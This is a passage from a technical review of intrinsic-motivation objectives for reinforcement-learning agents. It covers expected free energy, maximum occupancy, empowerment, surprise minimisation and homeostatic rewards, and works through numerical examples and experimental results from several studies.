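where $c(s,a)$ is the risk of action $a$. As in the earlier example of food on the nine-cell grid, this average is lowest when the agent always takes the action with the smallest risk. That gives the state a fixed value. One step earlier, the cost of each action is its own risk plus the expected value of the state it leads to. These are again fixed numbers, so the same argument applies, and so on back to the start.

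The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, plans over a finite horizon and expects to act optimally later. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote relax the first two assumptions by replacing the state with the agent's belief about it and the finite horizon with a discount factor. The optimal policy is still deterministic except for ties.

The condition that matters most is that nothing in the objective depends on how varied the agent's choices are. Suppose an agent can go left or right, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. Going left has a risk of 0.32 bits and going right 2.32. If it goes left 80% of the time, its behaviour matches its preference perfectly, but its average risk is 0.72 bits, more than if it always went left. The general relation is

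$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s'\mid a)\,\|\,P^*\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s')\,\|\,P^*\big]+I(A;S').$$

The first term on the right is the mismatch between the agent's overall behaviour and its preference. Sajid and colleagues are referring to this term when they describe visiting states in proportion to preference. The second term is the mutual information between action and outcome, or effective empowerment. Because the objective calculates risk separately for each action, it penalises this information, which leads the agent to maximise preference instead of matching it.

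A designer can restore variety by subtracting the entropy of the agent's choices, with weight $1/d$, from its average expected free energy. The best policy is then a softmax,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{-d\,G(s,a)},$$

where $d$ is called the inverse temperature. If two actions differ by 1 nat, the agent takes the better one 62% of the time at $d=0.5$ and practically always at $d=10$. This is the broader version of the theory that Kiefer defends, and the determinism proof doesn't apply to it.

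### Is empowerment expected free energy without risk?

Da Costa and colleagues show that expected free energy reduces to other well-known objectives when one removes parts of it. Ignoring prior preferences leaves information gain, the mutual information between hidden states and the observations they produce. Da Costa and colleagues identify this quantity with intrinsic motivation. This result is the most likely basis for the claim that empowerment is the special case of expected free energy in which risk is ignored.

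Information gain and empowerment are both mutual information, but between different variables. Information gain measures how much the agent will learn about the world from its senses, and empowerment measures how much its actions determine what happens. An agent watching a film in a language it is learning could have high information gain and no empowerment.

The claim also fails if one takes it literally. Dropping the whole risk term leaves only ambiguity, which measures the quality of the agent's senses and says nothing about what its actions achieve. Keeping the term but making the preference equal over $n$ states gives a risk of

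$$\log_2 n-H(S'\mid s,a),$$

which is lowest where outcomes are noisiest. On the nine-cell grid with the faulty machine in the centre, an ordinary move has a risk of 3.17 bits, while any action taken inside the machine has a risk of only 0.85. An agent without preferences would keep going back to the machine, the one place where its empowerment is zero. This is the noisy-television problem again, which Pazem and colleagues call a "curiosity trap". Empowerment and expected free energy without preferences can therefore favour opposite actions.

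### Two uncertain food sources

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (September 2026) compared all three objectives on the 5 by 5 grid introduced earlier, where the agent has to find out which food sources are full. The two sources are eight moves apart. The agent can hold up to 30 units of energy, spends one per step and gains 15 when it is at a source that has food. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. Anywhere else, its food signals are random, with even odds, so it has to rely on its estimate of the probability that each source has food, which drifts towards 50%.

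The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid having zero energy, because Mylonas and Moreno-Bote wanted to build in as little structure as possible. The maximum occupancy agent had $\beta=0$. Both used a discount factor of 0.99, so they looked about 100 steps ahead. The empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, because ten would have taken far more computing power.

The maximum occupancy agent kept moving between the two sources. The active inference agent, in its deterministic form, went to one and stayed close to it. The empowerment agent also reached one source and explored only the area around it, but its five-step horizon was too short to detect the other source from there. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how empowerment would behave with a longer horizon.

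The maximum occupancy agent's behaviour changed at an energy level of about 15. Above that level, it varied its choices and often switched between food sources. At or below it, the agent headed for food much more directly. No cell is more than four moves from a source, but the source may be empty when the agent arrives, so the agent needs some energy in reserve to wait for a refill. The active inference agent also acted more predictably as its energy fell, but $d$ determined how predictable it was overall.

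Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied $d$ from 0.5 to 10, with 300 episodes per setting:

| Agent | Behaviour | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference, $d=0.5$ | Visits both sources in most episodes and nearly the whole grid | 539 steps |
| Active inference, $d=1.6$ | Reaches the second source in half of episodes, typically only once | – |
| Active inference, $d=2.5$ | Reaches the second source in 5% of episodes | – |
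| Active inference, $d=10$ | Spends 99.8% of its time at one source | 4,883 steps |
| Maximum occupancy | Visits both sources in 94% of episodes, spends 26% of its time at a source | Close to active inference at $d=0.8$ |

The matched comparison at the start of the report used $d=0.8$. In it, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the sources more than three times as often as the active inference agent, which spent 41% of its time at a source. The active inference agent did not match the maximum occupancy agent's coverage of the grid at any value of $d$. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that active inference trades exploration for survival, while maximum occupancy achieves both.

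They also report similar results for a second test, in which visiting a source can deplete it. But under the paper's formulas and settings, a source has the same 20% chance of emptying whether or not the agent is there. Either the formulas or the settings contain a misprint, or the second test repeated the first.

### The price of dying

A dead agent can't act, so the designer has to give death a fixed cost, $G^+$. If the agent stays dead forever and the preference gives death a weight of $10^{-6}$ against 1 for any living state, this cost follows from the preference:

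$$G^+=\frac{-\ln 10^{-6}}{1-0.99}\approx 1382 .$$

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 instead, which corresponds to a weight of 0.37. When they set it to 0, agents with $d$ below about 2.5 rated being nearly dead above being full of energy, because uninformative observations penalize each step away from food and death ends those penalties. With the consistent value of 1382, the agents lived much longer but covered little of the grid, and hardly varied their actions once their energy fell below about 10 to 15.

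They chose the middle value because it let the agent both survive and explore. The choice therefore made active inference look more varied than it would have under its stated preference, so it can't explain why the agent moved around less than its rival. But the agent in the main comparison was not acting on the preference the paper describes. The choice made almost no difference for the deterministic agent.

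### Does the prior keep the agent at one source?

The preference over living states is the same everywhere, so it can't hold the agent at a food source, but the other parts of the objective, ambiguity and risk, can. On a source, the agent observes that source perfectly, which lowers ambiguity by $\ln 2=0.69$ nats compared with a cell away from food. Risk is also lower there, because the agent can't be sure whether it will gain energy, and expected free energy rewards uncertain outcomes. If the agent has just checked the source, the chance of finding food on the next step is either 80% or 20%, and this uncertainty lowers risk by 0.50 nats.

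Each step on a source is therefore worth 1.19 nats more than a step elsewhere, and this advantage does not fade over time. An agent that travels to the other corner spends seven steps away from food and loses about 8 nats. Its greater uncertainty about what it will find there adds only 0.19 nats to the value of the trip. An agent that minimises expected free energy therefore stays at the source unless its survival depends on leaving.

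This result depends on a world in which the only informative places are those with food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that uncertainty in their grid is concentrated around the food. They expect an active inference agent to explore more widely where there are many things to find out, but they haven't tested this. A fairer test would put something worth observing away from the food, or make the agent's senses equally good everywhere.

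The temperature comparison has a less obvious limitation. At low $d$ the agent chooses its actions with a softmax, but when it works out the value of a future state it simply averages expected free energy over those choices. It gets no credit for the variety of its later actions, so random choices only make its future look worse. Kiefer's version would give that credit. In a world without noise, the value of a state would then be

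$$G(s)=-\frac1d\ln\sum_a e^{-d\,[g(s,a)+\gamma G(s')]},$$

where $g$ is the risk plus ambiguity of the next step. If $g$ is zero throughout life, substituting $V=-dG$ gives

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{\gamma V(s')},$$

which is the equation for the maximum occupancy agent. With equal preferences and equally good senses everywhere, the two approaches would thus produce the same behaviour, apart from how they treat death. The gap between them in the experiment is real, but it comes from ambiguity, noise and the missing credit for variety, and is not a general defect of prior preferences.

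Which agent does better also depends on the measure of success. The maximum occupancy agent made more trips between food sources and covered more of the grid, even at a similar lifespan, and these are natural measures of rich behaviour. But the agent that stayed on its food source lived about nine times as long as the most adventurous version, so it would probably be the better choice for a device that has to stay charged.

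In the version that rewards variety, a preference lets the designer decide how much variety the agent should give up for safety. The maximum occupancy principle fixes the value of death at zero, so in the earlier example with one harmless and one fatal action, the agent took the fatal one about once in six steps at $\gamma=0.9$. A preference against death that lowers this value to $-10$ reduces the rate to about once in 8,000 steps. The designer could also use goal shaping to make an agent travel, by preferring one food source now and the other later, but the agent would then be following the designer's timetable.

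## When does seeking predictability produce useful behaviour?

Someone who writes an agent's preferences has to know in advance what is good for it. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the agent learn its preferences from what it has already seen, using surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, which rewards familiar states. This can produce useful behaviour when the world keeps disrupting the agent, because sitting still then doesn't keep things familiar. Berseth and colleagues trained agents that played Tetris and kept their balance without any task reward. In a static maze, the agent stands in one place, as the dark-room objection predicts for agents that seek familiar states.

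### Rewarding the familiar

The agent starts each episode with an empty record and repeats the following cycle:

1. It acts and observes a new state $s_t$.
2. It receives the reward $r_t=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$, where $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a probability distribution fitted to the earlier states of the episode.
3. It adds $s_t$ to the record and refits the distribution, which gives new parameters $\theta_t$.
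4. It chooses its next action from $s_t$, $\theta_t$ and the time $t$.

The last step matters because the same state can earn a different reward later in the episode, once the agent has seen it more often. An agent that saw only $s_t$ would find these changes inexplicable. With $\theta_t$ and $t$ included, the reward follows a fixed rule, and the agent can plan for how its actions will change what is familiar. The total reward is also tied to entropy:

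$$\sum_t H(s_t)\le-\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)\big].$$

Raising the reward therefore pushes down an upper limit on the entropy of the states the agent visits.

Planning lets the agent accept surprise now in order to have less later. Suppose an agent has spent eight steps outdoors and seen eight kinds of weather once each. A nearby shelter always looks the same inside. The agent estimates probabilities by counting how often it has seen each view, and it starts each of the nine possible views with a count of one so that none has zero probability.

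| Step | Surprise if it enters the shelter | Surprise if it stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.09 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 2.66 | 3.08 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3.06 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 3.02 |

*In bits, if all kinds of weather keep occurring equally often.*

Going in costs an extra bit at first, but the agent has recovered the cost by the fourth step.

This method rewards predictability only in the narrow sense of familiarity, which often means stillness. A lamp that switches on or off at every step is perfectly easy to forecast, but it is lit half the time, so the method penalises the agent by 1 bit per step for watching it. The penalty for watching a lamp that is always on soon falls to almost nothing.

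### A set point learned on the job

For continuous states, such as a robot's joint angles, Berseth and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each variable. Leaving out a constant, the reward is

$$r=-\sum_i\left(\log\sigma_i+\frac{(s_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of variable $i$ so far in the episode. The second term is the squared penalty of a homeostatic term, with $\mu_i$ as the set point and $1/(2\sigma_i^2)$ as the strength of the pull towards it. The agent's own history supplies both.

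If a thermometer's past readings are 19, 20 and 21 degrees, the set point is 20 and the penalty for a reading of 22 is 3 nats higher than for a reading of 20. If the past readings are 10, 20 and 30, the set point is the same but the penalty is only 0.03 nats higher. The $\log\sigma$ term rewards the agent for narrowing the range, since halving $\sigma$ increases the reward by 0.69 nats per step.

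AIhub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (2020) describes the aim as an equilibrium that the agent can stably maintain. Such an equilibrium may not be healthy. For example, an agent whose first readings are 4, 5 and 6 degrees starts with a set point of 5, whereas with a higher set point fixed by a designer, it would look for warmth.

A designer can influence the learned set point by filling the record in advance. Berseth and colleagues put pictures of a box and a checkerboard into the Tetris agent's record, and it arranged its blocks to resemble them. They also gave a simulated humanoid 2,048 recorded states of walking, which sped up its learning and reduced its falls when combined with a reward for walking. Filling the record in effect gives the agent a prior preference, but its later experience dilutes that preference.

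### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff

Berseth and colleagues compared the method with a task-trained agent and two novelty-seekers, ICM and RND. ICM rewards prediction error, and RND rewards observations that a network has not yet learned to recognise.

The Tetris board was 4 squares wide and 10 high, with three-square pieces. Here the distribution records how often each square has been full. A square that was full 10% of the time adds 2.30 nats of surprise when it is full and 0.11 when it is empty, so the agent does best by keeping the board similar to how it has been, which requires clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, it played almost perfectly and without deaths, about as well as the agent trained to avoid deaths. The novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse.

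In two scenarios from the video game *Doom*, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs, which fill the screen with unusual images when they hit. The humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. When trained to seek novelty, it jumped off both. Results were averaged over six training runs for Tetris and *Doom*, and twelve for the humanoid.

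The agent still has to discover the stable situation before it can prefer it. In a haunted-house environment where enemies pursued the agent, the only safe room lay behind doors that moved between episodes. An agent that only minimised surprise didn't explore well enough to reach it. With a bonus for visiting new locations, the agent learned to search for the doors and tolerate high surprise on the way. The humanoid on a moving treadmill also needed a novelty bonus to develop a good walking gait. The two rewards can work together because novelty is measured over all of training and familiarity only within the current episode.

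### Why the world has to push back

Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable, meaning that disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing purposeful. To measure this, they compared the entropy of the states reached by three agents:

| Environment | Novelty-seeking (RND) | Random | Surprise-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| *Doom*, DefendTheLine | 19.6 | 19.9 | −23.4 |
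| *Gravitar* | 198.6 | 167.8 | 141.3 |
| *Berzerk* | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |
| *River Raid* | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |

*Estimated entropy over three runs. Values are comparable only within a row, and can be negative for continuous states.*

In Tetris, random play already produces nearly as much entropy as deliberate novelty-seeking, and only a capable player can produce much less. In *Berzerk*, an Atari game, random play is already close to the minimum entropy, so an agent learns little by minimising surprise. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason. In *Gravitar*, unlike in either of these games, an agent has plenty of room to raise or lower entropy relative to random play. In *River Raid*, the agent failed to minimise surprise and ended up with more entropy than random play.

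A large reduction in entropy doesn't guarantee useful behaviour either, if the agent can achieve it more easily than by learning a skill. The *Doom* agents learned to die as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar opening scene. In Tetris, quickly piling the pieces into a single tower also kept the entropy low. Berseth and colleagues had to make the *Doom* player invulnerable during training, and they let the Tetris board reset without ending the episode.

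The sign of the reward adds to this problem. In Tetris the reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero. An agent that loses 1 nat per step for 500 steps scores −500, while one that loses 5 nats per step and dies after ten steps scores −50. The maximum occupancy agent avoided death because every step of life added to its return, but here no step can add to it. When Berseth and colleagues fixed the length of the humanoid's episodes, it still learned to fall less on the cliff and the pedestal, though it had trouble on the treadmill. The humanoid's useful behaviour didn't depend on when the episode ended, but in *Doom* and Tetris the designers first had to stop the agent from gaining by ending the episode early.

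### Letting the agent choose a direction

If minimising surprise suits some worlds and maximising it suits others, an agent in an unknown world needs a way to choose. Zhao, Lin and colleagues pointed out in *A Mixture Of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that each objective assumes something about the entropy of the environment's dynamics, which the designer may not know. They trained one agent with two sets of skills, one to minimise surprise and one to maximise it, and alternated between them on a fixed schedule.

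Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the schedule with a choice based on results. Berseth was one of the co-authors. At the start of each episode the agent picks a direction, and for that whole episode its reward is either $\log p(s)$ or $-\log p(s)$. It also receives the chosen direction as part of its state, so that it knows which reward is in force. Afterwards it scores the choice by

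$$f=\left|\frac{H-H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution fitted to that episode's states and $H_{\text{rand}}$ is the average for an agent that acts at random. The idea is that a random agent can't control anything, so an agent whose entropy differs greatly from the random level must be exerting control.

Suppose random behaviour gives an entropy of 20, minimising gives 12 and maximising gives 23. The scores are 0.40 and 0.15, so the agent should settle on minimising. It can't be sure of this early on, because it may simply not have learned to maximise well yet. It therefore treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and adds a bonus of $\sqrt{\ln t/N}$ to each average score, where $N$ is how often it has tried that direction in $t$ episodes. If it has minimised 90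 times and maximised 10 times, the totals are 0.63 and 0.83, and it gives maximising another try. (Hugessen and colleagues also multiplied the bonus by a constant.)

### Does it choose well?

Hugessen and colleagues trained each type of agent five times, for 10 million steps per run. In the butterfly world, the agent catches butterflies that fly randomly, and each catch removes a source of disorder.

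| World | Always minimises | Always maximises | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Solves the game | Doesn't solve it | Minimises, solves the game |
| Static maze | Stands in place | Finds the goal | Maximises, finds the goal |
| Butterflies, 32 by 32 | Catches them | Avoids them | Minimises, catches more than half |
| Butterflies, 10 by 10 | Catches most | Avoids them | Maximises, avoids them |

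The adaptive agent picked the more useful objective in three of the four worlds, and neither objective alone did well in all three. It found the goal in the maze more consistently than the agent trained on the task reward, and survived as well as that agent in Tetris.

The adaptive agent clearly fails in the small butterfly world. A random agent catches most of the butterflies there, so it already has low entropy, and avoiding butterflies changes the entropy about as much as catching them does. Further tests on the large map show the same pattern. The adaptive agent avoided butterflies when they were everywhere and switched back and forth at moderate densities. It settled on minimising entropy, and caught nearly all the butterflies, only when they were very sparse. The score rewards any departure from random behaviour, even if the agent does worse as a result. Hugessen and colleagues therefore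 overstate the results when they conclude that the agent earns high rewards in all these purpose-built worlds.

The experiments also included MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games not designed around entropy. The adaptive agent generally found the direction in which it could change entropy more. This led to scores close to the task-trained agent's in *Freeway*, where the player crosses a busy road, and in *Breakout*. In *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, the task-trained agent and the random agent had similar entropy, so distance from random entropy doesn't indicate how well an agent plays those games, however well the agent optimises it. On the original *Freeway*, played from screen images, the adaptive agent scored slightly above the maximising agent and below the task-trained one, and the minimising agent scored zero.

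Choosing one direction for the whole state also causes a problem. Suppose a maze contains a television that the agent can switch on and off, and that shows static on 1,000 black-and-white pixels when on. A random agent has it on half the time, so each pixel is lit in a quarter of frames and the screen contributes 811 bits of entropy. Switching it off for good cuts this to 0, while leaving it on raises it to 1,000. Under the same kind of distribution, exploring a hundred cells of the maze adds only about 8 bits. The agent would therefore choose to minimise entropy and sensibly switch off the television, but the same reward would then discourage it from exploring the maze.

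### Later tests

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching between rewards keeps changing what the agent is trying to learn. Their own agent, PRIME, has one reward for both situations. It receives a bonus for what it can still learn about how the world works and a penalty for randomness that it can't learn away. They tested it on rebuilt versions of the small maze and the small butterfly world, with 15 runs per agent:

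| Agent | Butterflies caught, out of 6 | Best success rate in maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| Goes to the centre and stays | 2.45 | – |
| Surprise-minimising | 2.71 | 1% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

*Catches are averages over all of training. Maze figures average each run's best 20 consecutive episodes.*

Surprise minimisation still fails in the maze. Its success with butterflies looks much less impressive, because an agent that stands in the middle and waits for them to fly into it does nearly as well. The surprise-minimising agents trained for at most 250,000 steps, a small fraction of the 2024 training budget, so longer training might have widened their lead over the stationary agent.

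RND's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that an agent should choose between seeking novelty and seeking predictability, since RND only seeks novelty and did well in both worlds. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that the butterflies run out, which leaves no lasting noise to distract it. PRIME's designers gave it some help by making its novelty bonus depend on the number of butterflies left, so each catch gave it new states to explore. By the end of training, PRIME reached the maze's goal in only 4% of episodes, and the other agents without a task reward declined too. Furutanpey and Dustdar did not run the adaptive agent, so it is still unknown whether one reward works better than switching.

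Adding surprise minimisation to a task reward also gave disappointing results in one experiment. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared eight mice with simulated agents in an arena where a robot predator chased them. The mice often waited near the entrance before crossing. A standard agent, rewarded for reaching the goal and penalised for getting caught, never did. Han and colleagues added a penalty for surprise to try to make the agent cautious, but the agent still didn't wait. They attribute this to the penalty treating all surprises alike, which means it can discourage a move from danger to safety as much as one from safety to danger.

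Han and colleagues did not cleanly test the original method, because they measured surprise by how badly the agent's model predicted the next state rather than by how unfamiliar that state was. Their printed formula also has the opposite sign from the original and would reward surprise, though this may be a misprint.

Making caution more selective produced the intended behaviour. Agents were penalised for situations in which their choice of action made a large difference to their expected return, and the remembered penalty for getting caught was multiplied by 200. These agents waited in about 32% of runs, compared with 28% for the mice.

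## How do bodily needs and limited energy organise behaviour?

A surprise-minimising agent takes its set point from whatever it has experienced, good or bad. Homeostatic reinforcement learning fixes the set point in advance, as a body does, and rewards the agent for moving its internal state closer to that point. This gives the agent reasons to look for food, switch to water and stop when it has had enough, without a separate reward for each. But the reward gives little guidance once the agent has met its needs. Designers can also make energy matter without rewarding it, by letting the agent die when its energy runs out or by letting a low battery weaken its actions.

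### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an agent's drive as the distance between its internal state and its set point:

$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the level of one internal variable, such as blood sugar, and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The numbers $n$ and $m$ control how steeply drive rises and how different needs interact. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

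$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1}).$$

Take a single variable with a set point of 10, and let drive be the squared distance from it. A meal adds 2 units.

| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

When reward depends on bodily need, a meal gives a hungry agent a large reward and a full agent a penalty. An agent that received a fixed reward per meal would keep eating however full it was.

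The squared distance also makes the agent risk-averse. At level 6, a guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 12. A gamble that gives 4 units half the time and nothing otherwise provides the same amount of food on average, but its reward is either 16 or 0, which averages 8. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents likewise learned to prefer a place with a steady food supply over a riskier one with the same average.

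With several needs, the agent's priorities follow from the shape of the drive. Setting $n=4$ and $m=2$ leaves the example above unchanged for one need but makes two needs compete. If food and water both have a set point of 10, the rewards are:

| Food level | Water level | 2 units of food | 2 units of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 20.0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 16.8 |
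| 4 | 0 | 5.0 | 32.9 |

An agent that is equally hungry and thirsty can eat or drink first. After one meal, a drink is worth five times as much as a second meal, so the agent switches to drinking. Severe thirst also reduces the value of food. Keramati and Gutkin cite animal experiments in which one need suppresses another in this way, and they find it intuitive that people do not play chess or look for sex on an empty stomach.

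### Why later rewards must count for less

Maximising this reward is the same as keeping deviations small, provided that the agent discounts the future. Over a life that never ends, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, the drive it starts with, so it can increase the total only by reducing the discounted sum of its future drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for every discount factor below 1.

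Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), the agent has no reason to eat before it nearly starves. Suppose it is at level 4 and can either eat 6 units now or let its level fall to 0 and then eat 10. Eating now earns 36. Waiting earns −64 and then 100, which also adds up to 36. At $\gamma=0.9$, waiting is worth only 26, so the agent does better by eating now. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount rewards.

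### What simulated bodies learn

An agent with a set point can act before a disturbance occurs. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received a cue before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop had faded by the eighth. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing. They learned to warm up because a small deviation before the injection prevented a larger one afterwards.

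In another simulation, agents that knew nothing about their bodies could move an internal variable up or down by one unit per trial, starting 30 units from its set point. Over 1,500 trials, the average across 100,000 agents converged on the set point, and no agent strayed more than 61 units from it. An agent reaches an extreme only through a long run of moves in the wrong direction, and each such move brings a punishment that makes the next less likely. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals could learn to avoid lethal states this way without visiting them. This explanation works for gradual dangers like starvation, but not for sudden ones like walking off a cliff, where no smaller punishments come first.

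*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) proved that the link between reward and stability also holds in continuous time, and put an agent into a closed square. The agent had to regulate two resources in its body, with set points of 1 and 2, and drive was the straight-line distance between the resource levels and these set points. It had to learn where to find the resources and how its own body worked. It could walk, run, go to a resource, consume it or sleep. As it tired from moving, it could no longer run, and then could no longer walk. After too long without recovery, it could only sleep.

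At first, both of the agent's internal levels fell below zero. After about 3,000 iterations neither fell below 1 again, and by 8,000 the agent was approaching both set points. When one level ran low, it walked directly to the matching resource. The longest run, of 14,000 iterations, showed the same stable pattern. About 30% of the agent's actions were exploratory throughout.

The agent foraged and switched between needs without a separate reward for either. Laurencon and colleagues tested no other agent, so the results don't show how much of this behaviour came from the homeostatic reward. The agent rested because of the rules, as fatigue didn't count towards drive. It also survived internal levels below zero, so it could learn from mistakes that might have killed an animal.

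One comparison does support a reward based on drive. According to Laurencon and colleagues, a 2021 study by Yoshida's group found that simply rewarding an agent for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the group's later simulations, in which agents with continuous movements learned to control their whole bodies as a side effect of having to reach food. The method has also worked with camera images and on real robots. The review describes these results in words, without figures showing how varied the behaviour was.

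Yoshida and colleagues expect more surprising behaviour when needs depend on one another. For example, a fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps the immune system return to normal. An agent that plans ahead could accept such a temporary deviation, whereas one that always reduced its present drive would not.

### Three ways to make energy matter

Studies of agents with "energy" often combine three mechanisms that affect behaviour differently. A set-point reward makes the agent prefer one energy level to others. With death at zero energy, a half-full battery differs from a full one only in that the agent will have to find food sooner. When energy limits what actions can do, a low battery makes the agent weaker or clumsier even before the energy runs out.

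| Study | Set-point reward | Death | Energy or fatigue limits actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keramati and Gutkin | Yes | No | No |
| Laurencon and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, through fatigue |
| Maximum occupancy agents in four rooms | No | Yes | Only at zero energy |
| Yoshida and Man, open field | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belikov (proposed) | No | No | Yes |

*The last two studies appear below.*

A set-point reward doesn't always give an agent a reason to stay alive. Suppose the agent's level is stuck at 8, for a drive of 4, and a nearby trap would drain it to 0 and end the episode. If the reward at each step is the negative of the drive, staying alive at $\gamma=0.99$ gives a return of $-4/(1-0.99)=-400$, while the trap gives $-100$ once, so the agent does better by dying. If the reward is instead the reduction in drive, staying alive gives a return of 0 and the trap gives $4-100=-96$, so the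 agent avoids the trap.

These two rewards lead to the same behaviour only if the agent never dies. Rewarding the reduction in drive has the same effect as penalising a dead agent for its final deviation forever, which discourages starvation. It doesn't discourage being killed by a predator while all internal variables are at their set points, because the agent's drive doesn't change and it loses no future reward. The maximum occupancy agent, by contrast, loses future reward whenever it dies.

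### An agent stuck on a toy

Belikov wants scarce energy to stop agents from playing with one toy indefinitely, the problem described earlier. For example, suppose a robot's reward is high when its actions can be inferred from the final state. The robot can write random symbols in a notebook, and because these are unpredictable beforehand but readable afterwards, each one earns the full reward. The robot then never needs to do anything else.

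In his design, energy affects how well the agent can act. The agent chooses an action $a$, but its body carries out

$$a_{\text{effective}}=m(e)\,a+\sigma(e)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $e$ is its energy, $m$ shrinks as energy falls, and $\sigma$ sets the size of a random error $\varepsilon$ that grows as energy falls. Using his suggested formulas, and assuming that the agent's actions have a variance of 1, empowerment is 3.1 bits with a 90% charge, 0.30 bits at half charge and about 0.001 bits at a tenth. The agent has an incentive to eat, although food brings no reward of its own.

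A simpler example shows how limited energy can make an agent seek food. Suppose an agent gains 4 bits per step from playing with a 16-setting switch and 2.32 bits per step from walking. Food is ten steps from the switch, a full battery lasts 50 steps, and an agent with no energy can do nothing. When the agent arrives at the switch from the food, it has enough energy for 40 more steps. It can play until it dies, or it can play for 30 steps, walk to the food and back, and repeat. At $\gamma=0.99$, going for food yields a discounted total of 343 bits, while staying yields 132. Going for food is better for any discount factor above about 0.90.

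As Belikov argues, the agent cannot stay at the switch permanently without running out of energy. But the far-sighted agent still spends 60% of its life there and the rest on one path to the food. It has no reason to explore anything else. A greedy agent may not leave at all, because playing with the switch drains its battery no faster than standing in the next cell would. To leave, it needs a planning horizon long enough to reach the food. The empowerment agent in the four-room experiment had such a horizon and went back and forth between its favourite spot and the food.

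His other remedy is competition from other agents, but he points out that two agents might each settle on their own toy. Two agents that can send messages might also become each other's toy. If one picks messages at random and the other answers predictably, the first fully controls what it hears next, and the exchange can produce reward forever without accomplishing anything.

Belikov proposes to test the effect of scarce energy in a world where predators catch prey to regain energy. The measurements would include time spent on toys, the area covered and the energy level at which an agent starts to pursue prey. In one comparison, energy would have no effect on actions. In another, stationary food would replace the prey, since an agent might follow moving prey for reasons unrelated to hunger. Belikov has published the design, but no one appears to have run the experiment.

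### When one agent's hunger affects another

A set point can also involve another agent's body. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) bases its simplest experiment on studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can only wait. Each agent has high or low energy, and an agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

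Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. The first knew and cared only about its own energy. The second could also observe the Partner's energy. The third couldn't observe it, but its drive included the Partner's:

$$D=D_{\text{Possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}.$$

The fourth had both the observation and the coupling. An agent's own drive was $-\ln P^*$, where the preference $P^*$ was 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so moving from low to high energy reduced its drive by 2.94.

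If the Possessor is full and the Partner is hungry, passing the food carries a 10% risk of becoming hungry, an expected loss of 0.29. The Possessor gains nothing from passing without coupling, but coupling adds a gain of $0.5\times2.94=1.47$, so it passes the food. If both are hungry, eating is worth 2.94 and passing 1.47, so the Possessor feeds itself first. In a one-step calculation, any coupling weight above 0.1 makes a full agent share.

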